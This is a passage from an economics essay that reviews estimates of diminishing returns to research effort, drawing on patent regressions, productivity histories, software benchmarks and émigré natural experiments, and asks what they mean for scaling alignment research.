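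The firm-level estimates also measure the effect of one firm doubling its R&D while its rivals do not, rather than the effect of the whole industry doubling. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert's "predatory effect" makes the firm's exponent higher than the industry's. But the firm's discoveries may also help its rivals, who then file patents that the regression does not credit to the firm. The first effect makes the estimate too high for the industry and the second makes it too low, and they may not cancel.

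Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated their own exponents from about 150 deep-learning models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classified images or detected objects in them. For each model, they estimated the computing power used to train it, and they used a neural network to infer the team's human capital (roughly, its skill and experience) from its members' publication records. They then compared models from around the same time, so that the teams being compared could draw on much the same knowledge.

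In the pooled estimates for the two tasks, the exponent on human capital was 0.28 or 0.30, depending on the specification. Doubling a team's human capital would improve its rate of progress by 21 to 23 percent. The exponent on computing power was around half as large, and doubling both inputs would raise the rate of progress by only about 30 percent.

Comparing contemporaries holds knowledge fixed, but it leaves out most of what economists mean by stepping on toes. If two teams spend the same year on the same idea, both of their models may score well, and the regression does not count the duplication as a loss. The estimate describes diminishing returns within a project. The exponent for a whole field could be lower, because teams duplicate one another's work, or higher, because a field can add new projects instead of enlarging existing ones.

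### The meta-regression

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates in a meta-regression. This method treats each estimate as an observation and regresses it on features of its study, such as the countries covered, the measure of research input and the statistical technique. It gives an average and indicates which of the researchers' choices raise or lower the estimates.

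The average exponent was around 0.2, which Sequeira and Neves describe as quite small. Taken at face value, it means doubling research resources speeds up knowledge production by about 15 percent, and a field would need 32 times its present resources to work twice as fast.

They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to prefer some results over others. Positive, statistically significant estimates are usually easier to publish. When studies that found little or no effect go unpublished, a simple average of the published estimates overstates the true effect.

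Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research input by labour, which suggests that the overall average of 0.2 is somewhat too low for adding researchers. That average covers research resources in general, including money, and doubling a budget need not double the staff. But a regression on labour alone also attributes to researchers what their equipment contributed, so the higher estimates don't isolate the effect of adding people.

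Estimates were lower when resources were measured by the whole population, most of whom do no research. They were also lower in samples restricted to rich countries. One possible explanation is that rich countries already employ many researchers and are further along a curve on which the local exponent falls, as it does in the search model. Another is that rich countries resemble one another, which leaves a regression less variation to work with, so the lower estimates would reflect a limitation of the data rather than a lower exponent.

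Including variables for international linkages, which matter because a country's researchers also use foreign discoveries, raised the estimates too. So did using population as a proxy for existing knowledge and using instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of research effort from that of other factors that change with it. If instrumental variables tend to give higher values, ordinary regressions may be biased downwards.

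An average across such different studies isn't an estimate for any particular field. If the exponent were 0.1 in one industry and 0.6 in another, the average could correctly be 0.2 but still be a poor estimate for either industry.

### Where the value of 3/4 comes from

A λ of 3/4 implies that doubling research effort raises progress by 68 percent, more than four times the gain at 0.2. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which argues that research productivity has fallen across the American economy, uses this value in an appendix. The paper's main results use λ = 1, and the appendix assumes 3/4, without estimating it, to check that the conclusions hold under a different value.

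Bloom and colleagues explain the choice of 3/4 without citing a measurement, and write that "there is no consensus on what value of λ one should use". They mention work by Kremer that considers values above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from a larger network. They also mention a model by Zeira in which patent races and duplication occur even when λ equals 1.

In their earlier model, Jones and Williams varied the strength of duplication to test how far their conclusions depended on it, so their work does not settle the value of λ. The 3/4 figure seems to be a convenient round number for moderate duplication.

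The first reason Bloom and colleagues give for preferring an exponent of 1 concerns weaker recruits. They measure research effort by dividing spending by the wages of college graduates, so someone who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. In the earlier example, a second hundred researchers each contributed 0.6 units, which gave an exponent of 0.68 when effort was measured by headcount. If wages reflected this difference exactly, the second hundred would count as 60 researchers. Output and measured effort would then both rise by 60 percent, and the exponent would be 1.

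They also expect λ to be lower for a sudden increase in research than for the gradual, decades-long increases they study, so a high λ suits their purpose. Regressions that rely on year-to-year changes come closer to the short-run value.

Neither 0.2 nor 0.75 is necessarily a mistake. The 0.2 figure is an average of estimates, many of them affected by weak recruits, rapid changes and poor data, while 0.75 is an assumption for a long-run study in which the measure of effort already allows for talent. But the two values cannot both describe the same doubling of the same field, and a field that plans to double its headcount quickly has less reason to use 0.75.

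The choice of λ mattered little to Bloom and colleagues, because they wanted to know whether research productivity had fallen, and λ changes only the size of the fall. They call halving the growth of research effort, which amounts to setting λ at 0.5, "an extreme adjustment". The average in the meta-regression is lower than 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the 23-fold increase in American research effort since the 1930s would less than double what that effort can achieve.

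### Why long histories cannot settle the value

Erdil and colleagues show that the history of the American economy can't be used to choose between exponents of 1, 0.75 and 0.2 because, as with Jones's evidence, the data determine little beyond the ratio λ/β.

Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and research effort by 4.65 percent a year, close to the American record. In the growth equation, rising effort raises the growth rate of productivity by λ × 4.65 percent a year, while accumulating knowledge lowers it by β × 1.5 percent a year. The growth rate stays steady if the two effects are equal.

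| λ | β | Upward push | Downward push | Growth rate after effort suddenly doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.65% | 4.65% | 3.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.325 | 3.49% | 3.49% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.93% | 0.93% | 1.7% |

All three rows imply the same history of steady 1.5 percent growth. They differ only in what they predict if research effort suddenly departs from its trend, and American research effort has never abruptly doubled. Bloom and colleagues report the β of 3.1 used in the first row.

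Real data aren't perfectly smooth, so they contain a little information about λ. Between 1948 and 2014, the correlation between the logarithms of American productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974. According to Erdil and colleagues, this makes the 67 annual observations equivalent to about three for separating λ from β. More years of steady growth would barely help.

They could not use the ordinary regression because American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Instead, they fitted a version of the growth equation with random fluctuations, choosing the parameters that made the observed history most likely. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Two standard errors on either side give a range from about −0.3 to 3.0, which includes every proposed value.

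The range also includes zero, which Erdil and colleagues could not reject at conventional significance levels (p = 0.13). They suggest that any serious measure of research input should at least beat λ = 0, and report that often no available measure does. People who think more researchers produce more progress therefore need grounds other than these data, which also cannot be used to estimate how much more. Still, the failure to reject zero is little reason to believe that researchers are useless.

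Their estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise. With negative values of λ ruled out, it is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06.

The same problem probably affects some of the patent studies. Besiroglu and colleagues list estimates of φ, the exponent on existing knowledge, alongside those of λ. Porter and Stern's simplest regressions put φ between 0.84 and 1.19, and Abdih and Joutz put it at 1.44. If φ is above 1, β is negative and a fixed number of researchers would produce ever faster growth, which hardly fits the record Jones described. More likely, the stock of knowledge and the number of researchers rose together, and the regressions attributed some of the researchers' effect to the stock. In that case, those regressions' estimates of λ are too low.

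Comparing countries, as Porter and Stern did, should help because countries can have different numbers of researchers in the same year. But countries with many researchers also tend to have better universities, larger companies and more patent lawyers. An analyst who leaves these out will attribute their effects to headcount and overestimate λ.

### Estimates from software

For the chess engine Stockfish, the data are good enough to estimate λ and β separately, because research effort did not simply rise in step with the program's progress. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of playing strength from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency gains. They used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform where developers test changes to the program, as the input.

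They estimated a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31 percent. This time, they could reject λ = 0 fairly clearly (p = 0.004). They also fitted the equation to the first 80 percent of the data and used it to predict the rest. It predicted slightly better with λ left free than with λ set to zero. They chose the cut-off so that the earlier part included the program's sudden jump in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network.

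This is probably the best statistical estimate for a single, well-defined research problem, but its input is the number of tests rather than the number of people. The number of tests can rise because more developers have ideas, because each developer submits more variants, or because the platform has more computing power. We therefore can't infer from an exponent of 0.39 on experiments how much a second team of developers would have contributed.

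Erdil and colleagues also examined four areas of software in which they counted people, using the number of distinct authors publishing on the subject. They had only one figure for the long-run speed of progress in each area, which is too little to fit the equation, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for λ had a median of 1 and ran from about 0.08 to 12.7, with a 5 percent chance of lying beyond either end.

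| Area | Median λ | Central 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.65 |
| Logical satisfiability solvers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.77 |

The medians are not good evidence of increasing returns because the ranges are so wide. For computer vision, doubling the number of authors could multiply the rate of progress by anything from 1.22 to more than 60. One data point considerably narrowed the estimates of the ratio λ/β but barely changed those of λ itself.

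### Biases in the data

Even if λ and β could be separated, errors in measuring effort and progress would distort the result.

Patent counts depend on law as well as on research. Suppose a court decision makes software patentable and filings double without any increase in research. An analyst who measures effort by patents will conclude that effort doubled with no effect on progress, and will estimate a λ that is too low. If patents instead measure output, the analyst will mistake the extra filings for faster discovery, and the estimate of λ can be too high or too low, depending on whether the number of researchers was rising or falling at the time.

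Measuring effort by spending creates a different problem, because large increases in spending push up prices. Suppose the true λ is 0.75 and a government doubles its research budget, but competition for scientists raises wages by 25 percent. Actual research effort rises by a factor of 1.6, and progress by a factor of 1.42. Comparing progress with spending then gives an exponent of 0.51. Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, corrects for this if the wage series is accurate. Theirs covers male graduates in general, so the correction would be too small in a field where specialists' pay rose faster.

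Causation can also run from progress to effort. Funders and researchers may choose fields that already look promising. Progress then attracts people, but the regression counts it as their effect, so the estimate of λ is too high. But a government might also respond to slow progress on a disease by spending more on it. In that case the largest increases in effort go to the hardest problems, and the estimate of λ is too low.

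The usual remedy is an instrument, which is something that affects progress only by changing the number of researchers. A lottery for research grants would be close to ideal. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument for Stockfish that they considered credible, so they warn that their estimate could be too high or too low. Sequeira and Neves found that studies with instruments report higher exponents, which suggests that estimates made without instruments tend to be too low, at least in settings where economists could find an instrument.

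Measurement error may be part of the reason, because random errors in measured research effort pull the estimated exponent towards zero. In the simplest case, the estimate equals the true λ multiplied by the share of the variation in measured effort that reflects real differences in effort. A true λ of 0.75 would be estimated as 0.2 if that share were about 27 percent.

Measurement error in research effort should be judged against the variation that remains after the regression accounts for the stock of knowledge. At a correlation of 0.974, only about 5 percent of the variation in American research effort remains. Even if governments count researchers well, errors too small to see in a graph of the number of researchers could easily make up most of that remainder. An estimate of 0.2 is therefore compatible with a substantially higher true value, but only if the error is large relative to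 the remaining variation, and nobody has shown that it is.

### Values that forecasters assume

Estimates of λ are so uncertain that people who forecast the effects of AI on research mostly assume a value. To illustrate their growth model, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed an exponent of 0.4 on research labour and a φ of 0.5, because both figures were consistent with the studies they had reviewed. With these values, their model predicts American productivity growth of 0.5 to 1.3 percent a year, which matches recent experience. This match gives some support to the combination of values but is weak evidence for the 0.4 alone, for the same reason that three different exponents fit the history above.

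*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If knowledge did not get harder to find, a tenfold increase in pace would need 10 times the research effort at λ = 1, about 22 times at λ = 0.75, about 320 times at λ = 0.4, and about 100,000 times at λ = 0.2. The β of 3.1 that the paper cites assumes λ = 1.

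The value 0.4 also came up in an online exchange about how much AI systems would speed up AI research. One participant had used it as roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. He named no study, so the figure rests on his recollection. The average in the economics literature is half as large, which implies a harsher penalty. The figure's closeness to the Stockfish estimate doesn't confirm it, because Stockfish's exponent applies to tests.

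In another online discussion, a commenter guessed that an AI company such as Anthropic would get about 1.5 times the research output from twice the researchers and about 1.18 times from twice the chips, putting question marks after both numbers. They correspond to exponents of 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for chips. The ratio between the two exponents is close to what Besiroglu and colleagues found for image classification, but each exponent is roughly twice their pooled estimate.

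The commenter noticed that his guess conflicted with how companies spend money. Under standard assumptions about competition, a company whose exponent for researchers is 2.5 times its exponent for chips should spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. He thought that Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the predicted ratio. He blamed the assumptions, since companies pay staff partly in shares and may be unable to train and manage new hires any faster. The discrepancy could also mean that he had overestimated what additional researchers contribute.

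## Field histories: evidence that ideas get harder to find

Regressions can separate λ from β only when research effort changes independently of progress, which seldom happens. A field's history can more easily show how much more effort it now takes to keep up the old rate of improvement. Bloom and colleagues studied this for computer chips, crops, medicines, American firms and the American economy as a whole. In nearly every case it took more effort than before, often more than ten times as much.

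### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field improves, divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old value. The definition treats an idea as something that improves a product by a fixed percentage. They acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

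Firms usually report how much they spend on research, not how many people do it, so Bloom and colleagues divide spending by graduates' wages to get a number of "effective researchers". A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when graduates earn $50,000 counts as 200 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. Using spending alone would be misleading because wages rise as an economy grows richer, so growth per dollar would fall even if every researcher stayed as productive as before.

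"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" studies narrow fields because economy-wide totals can mislead. If an economy doubles both the number of researchers and the number of products, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity would appear to have halved for the economy, though it hadn't changed for any product.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

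The table compares growth in effort with growth in output. For chips, crops, firms and the whole economy, output is a yearly growth rate. For new drugs, it is the number approved each year, and for diseases, the years of life saved by lower mortality. The crop figures count only research on better seeds, and the disease figures measure effort by the number of publications on clinical trials.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Output multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
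|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 0.6 | 41 |
| Chip density | 1971 to 2014 | 18 | 1.0 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969 to 2009 | 23 | 1.3 | 19 |
| Cotton yields | 1969 to 2009 | 11 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969 to 2009 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2014 | 9 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Cancer mortality | 1975 to 2006 | 14 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
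| Heart disease mortality | 1968 to 2011 | 24 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | 3.8 | 0.4 | 9.2 |

Chip density grew a steady 35 percent a year throughout the period, doubling about every two years, but by the end this growth took 18 times as much research effort. For corn, effort rose to 23 times its initial level while yearly growth fell by more than half. Output rose for cotton and cancer, but by much less than effort.

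Research productivity can fall quickly even in a field with high returns to research effort. Research effort on chips grew by 6.8 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, so r (the returns to research effort) was about 5. For the American economy r was about 0.3, and for corn, soybeans and wheat about 0.15. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast that it used up the easier improvements sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips made the expansion worthwhile anyway.

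These values of r are rough. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculations with two other wage series, because college graduates may have become a less select group as more people went to college. This raised r for the American economy to about 0.4 and left r for chips near 5. The choice of output measure made more difference. When they used the productivity of farming as a whole instead of the yields of single crops, r was between 0.4 and 0.7.

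The results for firms come from publicly traded companies. Bloom and colleagues tracked the sales of 469 of them for three decades, and about 12 percent became more productive at research. Companies tend to go public while they are growing fast, so part of the average decline may reflect firms getting older rather than ideas getting harder to find. The blog Nintil reports that Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States, to firms in Germany and China, and also found a decline.

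### Software

Software research is closer to alignment research than corn research is, and its returns look better. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Their estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so they could not rule out a value of 1.

A simpler method, dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55 percent) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23 percent), gives a much higher r of 2.4. This method is reliable only once growth has settled to its long-run pace. At an r of 0.83, tests growing by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. If the fitted equation is right, much of Stockfish's progress would then have come from an early phase that could not last, and anyone who divides growth rates in a young project risks mistaking that phase for high returns.

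Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r are more informative than their estimates of λ for the four other areas of software they examined. The third column below follows from the growth rates they used.

| Area | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | Median r | Central 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
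| Logical satisfiability solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The range for satisfiability solvers is the only one entirely above 1, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. It relies on a two-year doubling time, inferred from the usual doubling time for chips and one paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

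For AI software, Forethought reviewed estimates of how quickly researchers cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 4 months in the board game Go. For training language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis of the cost of running language models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on about 6 months for both training and running models.

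At that rate efficiency quadruples every year, so r is above 1 unless research effort also quadruples every year. Forethought measures effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that this number probably grew more slowly than efficiency. If efficiency instead doubled every 14 months, it would grow only 1.8-fold a year, about as fast as the number of authors in computer vision, and r would be close to 1.

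These calculations leave out the computing power that AI companies use for experiments. That computing power also grew, so the returns to researchers alone may be lower than these figures suggest. On the other hand, Forethought's figures leave out new capabilities, which may have mattered more than doing existing tasks more efficiently.

### Which research to count

These histories depend on matching a field's progress to the research that caused it. For chips, Bloom and colleagues used the research spending of about 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents reduces the estimated fall in research productivity from 18-fold to 8-fold. Counting only Intel's research raises it to 347-fold, because Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

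The results for crops and cancer are just as sensitive to how research effort is measured. If effort includes research on pesticides and other crop protection as well as seeds, it rises 5-fold instead of 23-fold for corn, and research productivity in cotton increases. Measuring cancer research effort by all publications instead of clinical trials shrinks the decline in research productivity from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold.

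Bloom and colleagues dropped several cases because they couldn't match inputs to outputs. For example, they wanted to include the falling price of light, but it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add these up. The remaining cases are those with good records, so the sample probably favours long-established industries.

Guzey and co-authors (2021), whose criticism Erdil and colleagues discuss, argue that the findings do not hold under other reasonable measures of inputs, especially for chips. That seems too strong about the direction of the trend, since research productivity in chips falls under every definition that Bloom and colleagues tried. But it is a fair objection to using a precise value of r.

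### Whether researchers became less able

Ekerdt and Wu offer an explanation for falling research productivity that does not require ideas to have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as showing that the average researcher becomes less productive when workers of differing ability increasingly choose research over production. The decline lasts only until the share of workers in research stops growing.

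Bloom and colleagues try to allow for differences in researchers' ability by dividing research spending by wages, but Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu for the view that this may not be enough. Employers have to pay researchers roughly what they could earn elsewhere. If two people would be equally good managers but one is twice as good at research, they may be paid much the same and so count as equal in the measure.

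Even so, weaker recruits could hardly explain the whole decline. Suppose that each time the number of American researchers doubled, the newcomers were only half as productive as the existing researchers' average, and that wages reflected none of the difference. Average productivity would fall by a quarter with each doubling. A 23-fold increase is about four and a half doublings, so the average researcher would end up 27 percent as productive as at the start, a 3.7-fold decline. The actual decline is 41-fold, so a factor of about 11 would remain unexplained.

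For a growing field, it matters which explanation is right, since ideas would go on getting harder to find even after hiring stopped.

### Ideas or growth

Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues measured growth and inferred from it what had happened to ideas. Fort and colleagues measured the two separately by linking American private employers to their patents from 1977 to 2021. In their data, as in the earlier study, research spending rose (about threefold) while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, as did patents weighted by how often later patents cite them and "breakthrough" patents.

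Economists had found that patents per researcher were falling, and Fort and colleagues still find that patents per dollar fall when they look only at listed firms. But those firms' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent, so studies of them miss a growing part of American research.

Fort and colleagues find that firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship was if anything strongest in the later years. They argue that it should have weakened if patents had multiplied because firms were patenting more trivial ideas. The decline was in the growth that a firm's own patents did not account for. They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and also name regulation and market structure as possible influences on growth. They acknowledge that their estimates are not causal and that patents cover only some ideas.

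This is a serious challenge to the results for firms and for the whole economy, where many things besides research affect output. It is a much weaker challenge to the results for chips and corn. Transistors per chip and bushels per acre measure technical progress fairly directly, so changes in market structure probably don't explain why improving them took so much more research.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it increases its research spending. The exponent rose from 0.26 around 1977 to 0.48 around 2016, so the gain in patents from doubling a firm's spending rose from about 20 percent to 39 percent. This exponent describes firms rather than a whole field, but it would probably have fallen if crowding had steadily worsened as research expanded.

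Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found something similar in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Productivity became more responsive to research spending, and the return on an extra dollar rose sharply. They conclude that overall productivity stagnated anyway because research results go out of date faster than before and technological rivalry between firms has increased. A firm may need more research just to keep its position.

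Another objection, raised in a commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series, is that a constant percentage improvement may be the wrong benchmark for "harder". Measuring absolute gains instead reverses the conclusion for chips. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors that each researcher's work added to a chip increased more than 100,000-fold. The change of benchmark makes little difference for corn, because yields only roughly doubled and the gain per researcher, measured in bushels, still fell by a factor of more than 20.

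If β is between 0 and 1, absolute gains per researcher rise while percentage gains shrink, but if β is above 1, both shrink. Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues could therefore both be right if each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge and β is between 0 and 1. This would not reconcile their findings if β for the American economy were really above 3.

M. Clancy reviewed the debate for the OECD and found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense argument over "harder to find."

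### What the histories imply about λ

Long histories of a field reveal little beyond the ratio λ/β, so decades of falling research productivity don't show that parallel work carries a penalty. An 18-fold rise in research effort on chips, with steady growth in chip density, fits a λ of 1, meaning no such penalty, if each further improvement is harder to find. It also fits a λ and β of zero, with density growing by 35 percent a year whatever the researchers did, but that is hard to believe because the industry kept paying for research.

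Drug research hints that part of the decline comes from people working at the same time. Bloom and colleagues mention work by Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. A company has little reason to announce that a compound failed, so a rival may spend years on the same one. Any part of the decline that this duplication explains is an effect of λ, and β is correspondingly smaller.

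Some β values are also so large that they give a slight reason to suspect λ is below 1. With λ at 1, corn has a β of 7.2, so doubling yields makes each further percentage gain about 150 times harder. With λ at 0.2, β would be 1.4, and doubling yields would make each gain less than three times harder. But corn may be approaching a biological limit, which could also explain a steep rise in difficulty.

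The histories do show the ratio r, which is useful to a field with a deadline. According to the growth equation, if a field starts with almost no knowledge and keeps a constant staff I, its knowledge by a given date is proportional to I^(λ/β), or I^r. Doubling the staff would raise that knowledge by 77 percent at Stockfish's r of 0.83, and by 23 percent at the American economy's r of 0.3. How much further a larger field gets by a deadline therefore depends on r, while λ determines how much sooner it reaches a milestone. Alignment can't yet make much use of r, though, because it has no agreed scale for measuring knowledge.

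### Whether a young field behaves differently

Alignment is much younger than crop breeding or chip design, so its returns may follow a different course.

Gains probably come easily at first. In a young field, nobody has yet tried all the obvious ideas, and newcomers have less to learn before they can contribute. Ben Jones (2009), cited by Bloom and colleagues, found that inventors get their first patents at later ages than they used to and work in larger teams, which he attributes to the growing amount they have to learn. If good directions are plentiful relative to researchers, researchers also duplicate little of each other's work, and the search model gives a λ close to 1. Stockfish's early growth fits this picture. But some problems never offer easy gains. In a survey of algorithms that Forethought cites, close to half of the algorithm families saw practically no improvement in efficiency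 over several decades.

Alignment might instead start slowly and become easier. Some alignment researchers call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks agreed concepts and methods. Early work might achieve little until someone supplies them. The nearest parallel in these histories is cancer research, where productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In the mid-1980s, each clinical-trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. But cancer research was not a new field in 1975, so its history shows that productivity can rise for a decade without showing that this happens in young fields.

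Breakthroughs can also come late. In 2020, after decades of work on chess programs, a neural network produced a jump in Stockfish's performance. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model to data that included this jump, but jumps of that size were still rare in the model's simulations. The average returns of the preceding years would have been little help in predicting it.

If alignment does need a breakthrough, its λ may change along with its productivity. Before the breakthrough, researchers may crowd into the few directions that seem promising, which would keep λ low. Afterwards, they may be able to split the work into many separate projects. An estimate from the early period would then be too low for the later one, but a field that has yet to have its breakthrough is hard to distinguish from one that is stuck.

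Each new generation of AI models may also change the problem, for better or worse. It could give researchers better tools and new easy questions. Bloom and colleagues consider a similar possibility for the economy, in which each technology runs into diminishing returns but new ones, such as electric power after steam, keep research as a whole productive. The 41-fold decline in research productivity suggests that new technologies did not offset those diminishing returns. But AI models change far more often than an economy's sources of power, so that record is a weak guide to alignment research.

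New models can also make old results obsolete, as Ando and colleagues think happens increasingly in manufacturing. A method for checking one model's behaviour may fail on its successor. Crop protection is a close parallel because pests and weeds evolve resistance, so researchers must develop new chemicals just to maintain yields. Yield growth doesn't reflect the losses they prevent, which makes their research look less productive than it is.

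Suppose alignment researchers produce 10 useful results a year, and new models make a fifth of all existing results obsolete each year. The stock of useful results levels off at 50, when 10 are gained and 10 are lost each year. An observer who saw a constant staff making no net progress might conclude that ideas had run out, although the researchers were still finding as many as before. Doubling the staff would raise the stock to 100 results if λ is 1, or to about 71 if λ is 0.5, before it leveled off again.

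## Natural experiments and publication data on adding researchers to a field

The cleanest way to measure λ would be to double the number of researchers in some fields, leave other fields alone and compare their progress. Nobody has done this, but twice in the twentieth century political upheaval abroad sent scientists into some American research fields and hardly any into others. These scientists left home because of politics rather than the promise of their fields in America, so studying their arrival avoids much of the reverse causation that biases ordinary regressions.

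### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the Soviet period, the country's mathematicians had little contact with Western colleagues. The authorities opened their letters, and anyone who wanted to publish abroad needed special permission. The two communities came to specialise in different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but for every American paper on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet ones, compared with only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

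Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, treated this as a natural experiment. They calculated how closely the pre-1990 papers of each of about 29,000 American mathematicians matched the Soviet pattern of specialisation. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with high and low overlap. Mathematicians with little overlap made a reasonable comparison group because few émigrés worked in their fields. The émigrés' share of American papers rose to about 12 percent in the ten most Soviet-style fields but stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American-style ones.

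The Americans whose work most resembled the Soviets' became less productive. The regression implies that someone whose specialisation correlated perfectly with the Soviet pattern published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone with a correlation of zero. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period. Hardly anyone had a correlation close to perfect, so most people's losses were much smaller. The quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap published 15 to 20 percent fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 5 or 10 percent. People early in their careers became much more likely to stop publishing. Mathematicians who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the fall in highly cited work but produced no more of it than before.

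A λ below 1 predicts losses of this kind for existing researchers. But λ depends on total output, so Borjas and Doran also forecast how many papers American mathematicians would have published each year without the influx. They used one method for the 1990s and another for the whole period to 2008.

| Papers per year | 1992 to 1999 | 1992 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
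| Written by existing American mathematicians | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Difference between actual total and forecast | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled a gap without greatly enlarging American mathematics. But the two forecasts have different implications for λ. If the émigrés' papers measure the effort they added, and no researcher reduced another's output, the total should have exceeded the forecast by 371 papers a year in the first period and 433 in the second. The standard errors are about 190 and 167 papers. The first forecast therefore rules out proportional growth quite firmly. The second is compatible with anything from almost no growth to proportional growth, and its central value corresponds to a λ of about 0.66.

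The first forecast projects careers from before 1992 into the following decade, so its estimate of the émigrés' effect includes anything else that depressed publishing in the 1990s. The second compares mathematicians with different degrees of overlap during the same years, which deals with that problem but misses any benefit or harm that affected everyone equally.

A more basic difficulty is that research effort may hardly have risen. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in American departments that award mathematics PhDs rose from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell in the highest-ranked departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. Émigrés therefore took posts that Americans would otherwise have held. Some of the displaced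 Americans moved to lower-ranked institutions, and others left academia.

If one mathematician replaces another, the number of people doing research stays the same, so even with a λ of 1 we should expect no extra papers unless the newcomer is better. The episode is good evidence of what happens when a field gains applicants but not posts. Funding additional posts is different and could produce a better result.

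Limited journal space raises a similar problem. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that mathematicians with Soviet-style interests lost more where more émigrés had settled, and where they published in journals shared with the rest of the world. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, a small sample, these two factors account for about 80 percent of the variation. Competition for pages reduces how many papers an American publishes, but it needn't reduce how many theorems mathematicians prove. A regression on publications can't distinguish competition for pages from duplicated work.

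Borjas and Doran suggest that a field's growth may be limited by its leading researchers' time, since new results become part of the field only when those researchers absorb them. This would slow the field down even if it had plenty of academic posts and journal pages, so it would be a genuine reason for λ to be below 1. Borjas and Doran did not measure this effect.

### German Jewish chemists in the United States

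In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants whom it did not consider "Aryan", including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after the annexation of 1938. Of the 535 chemists on the faculties of German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those 93 went on to work in the United States.

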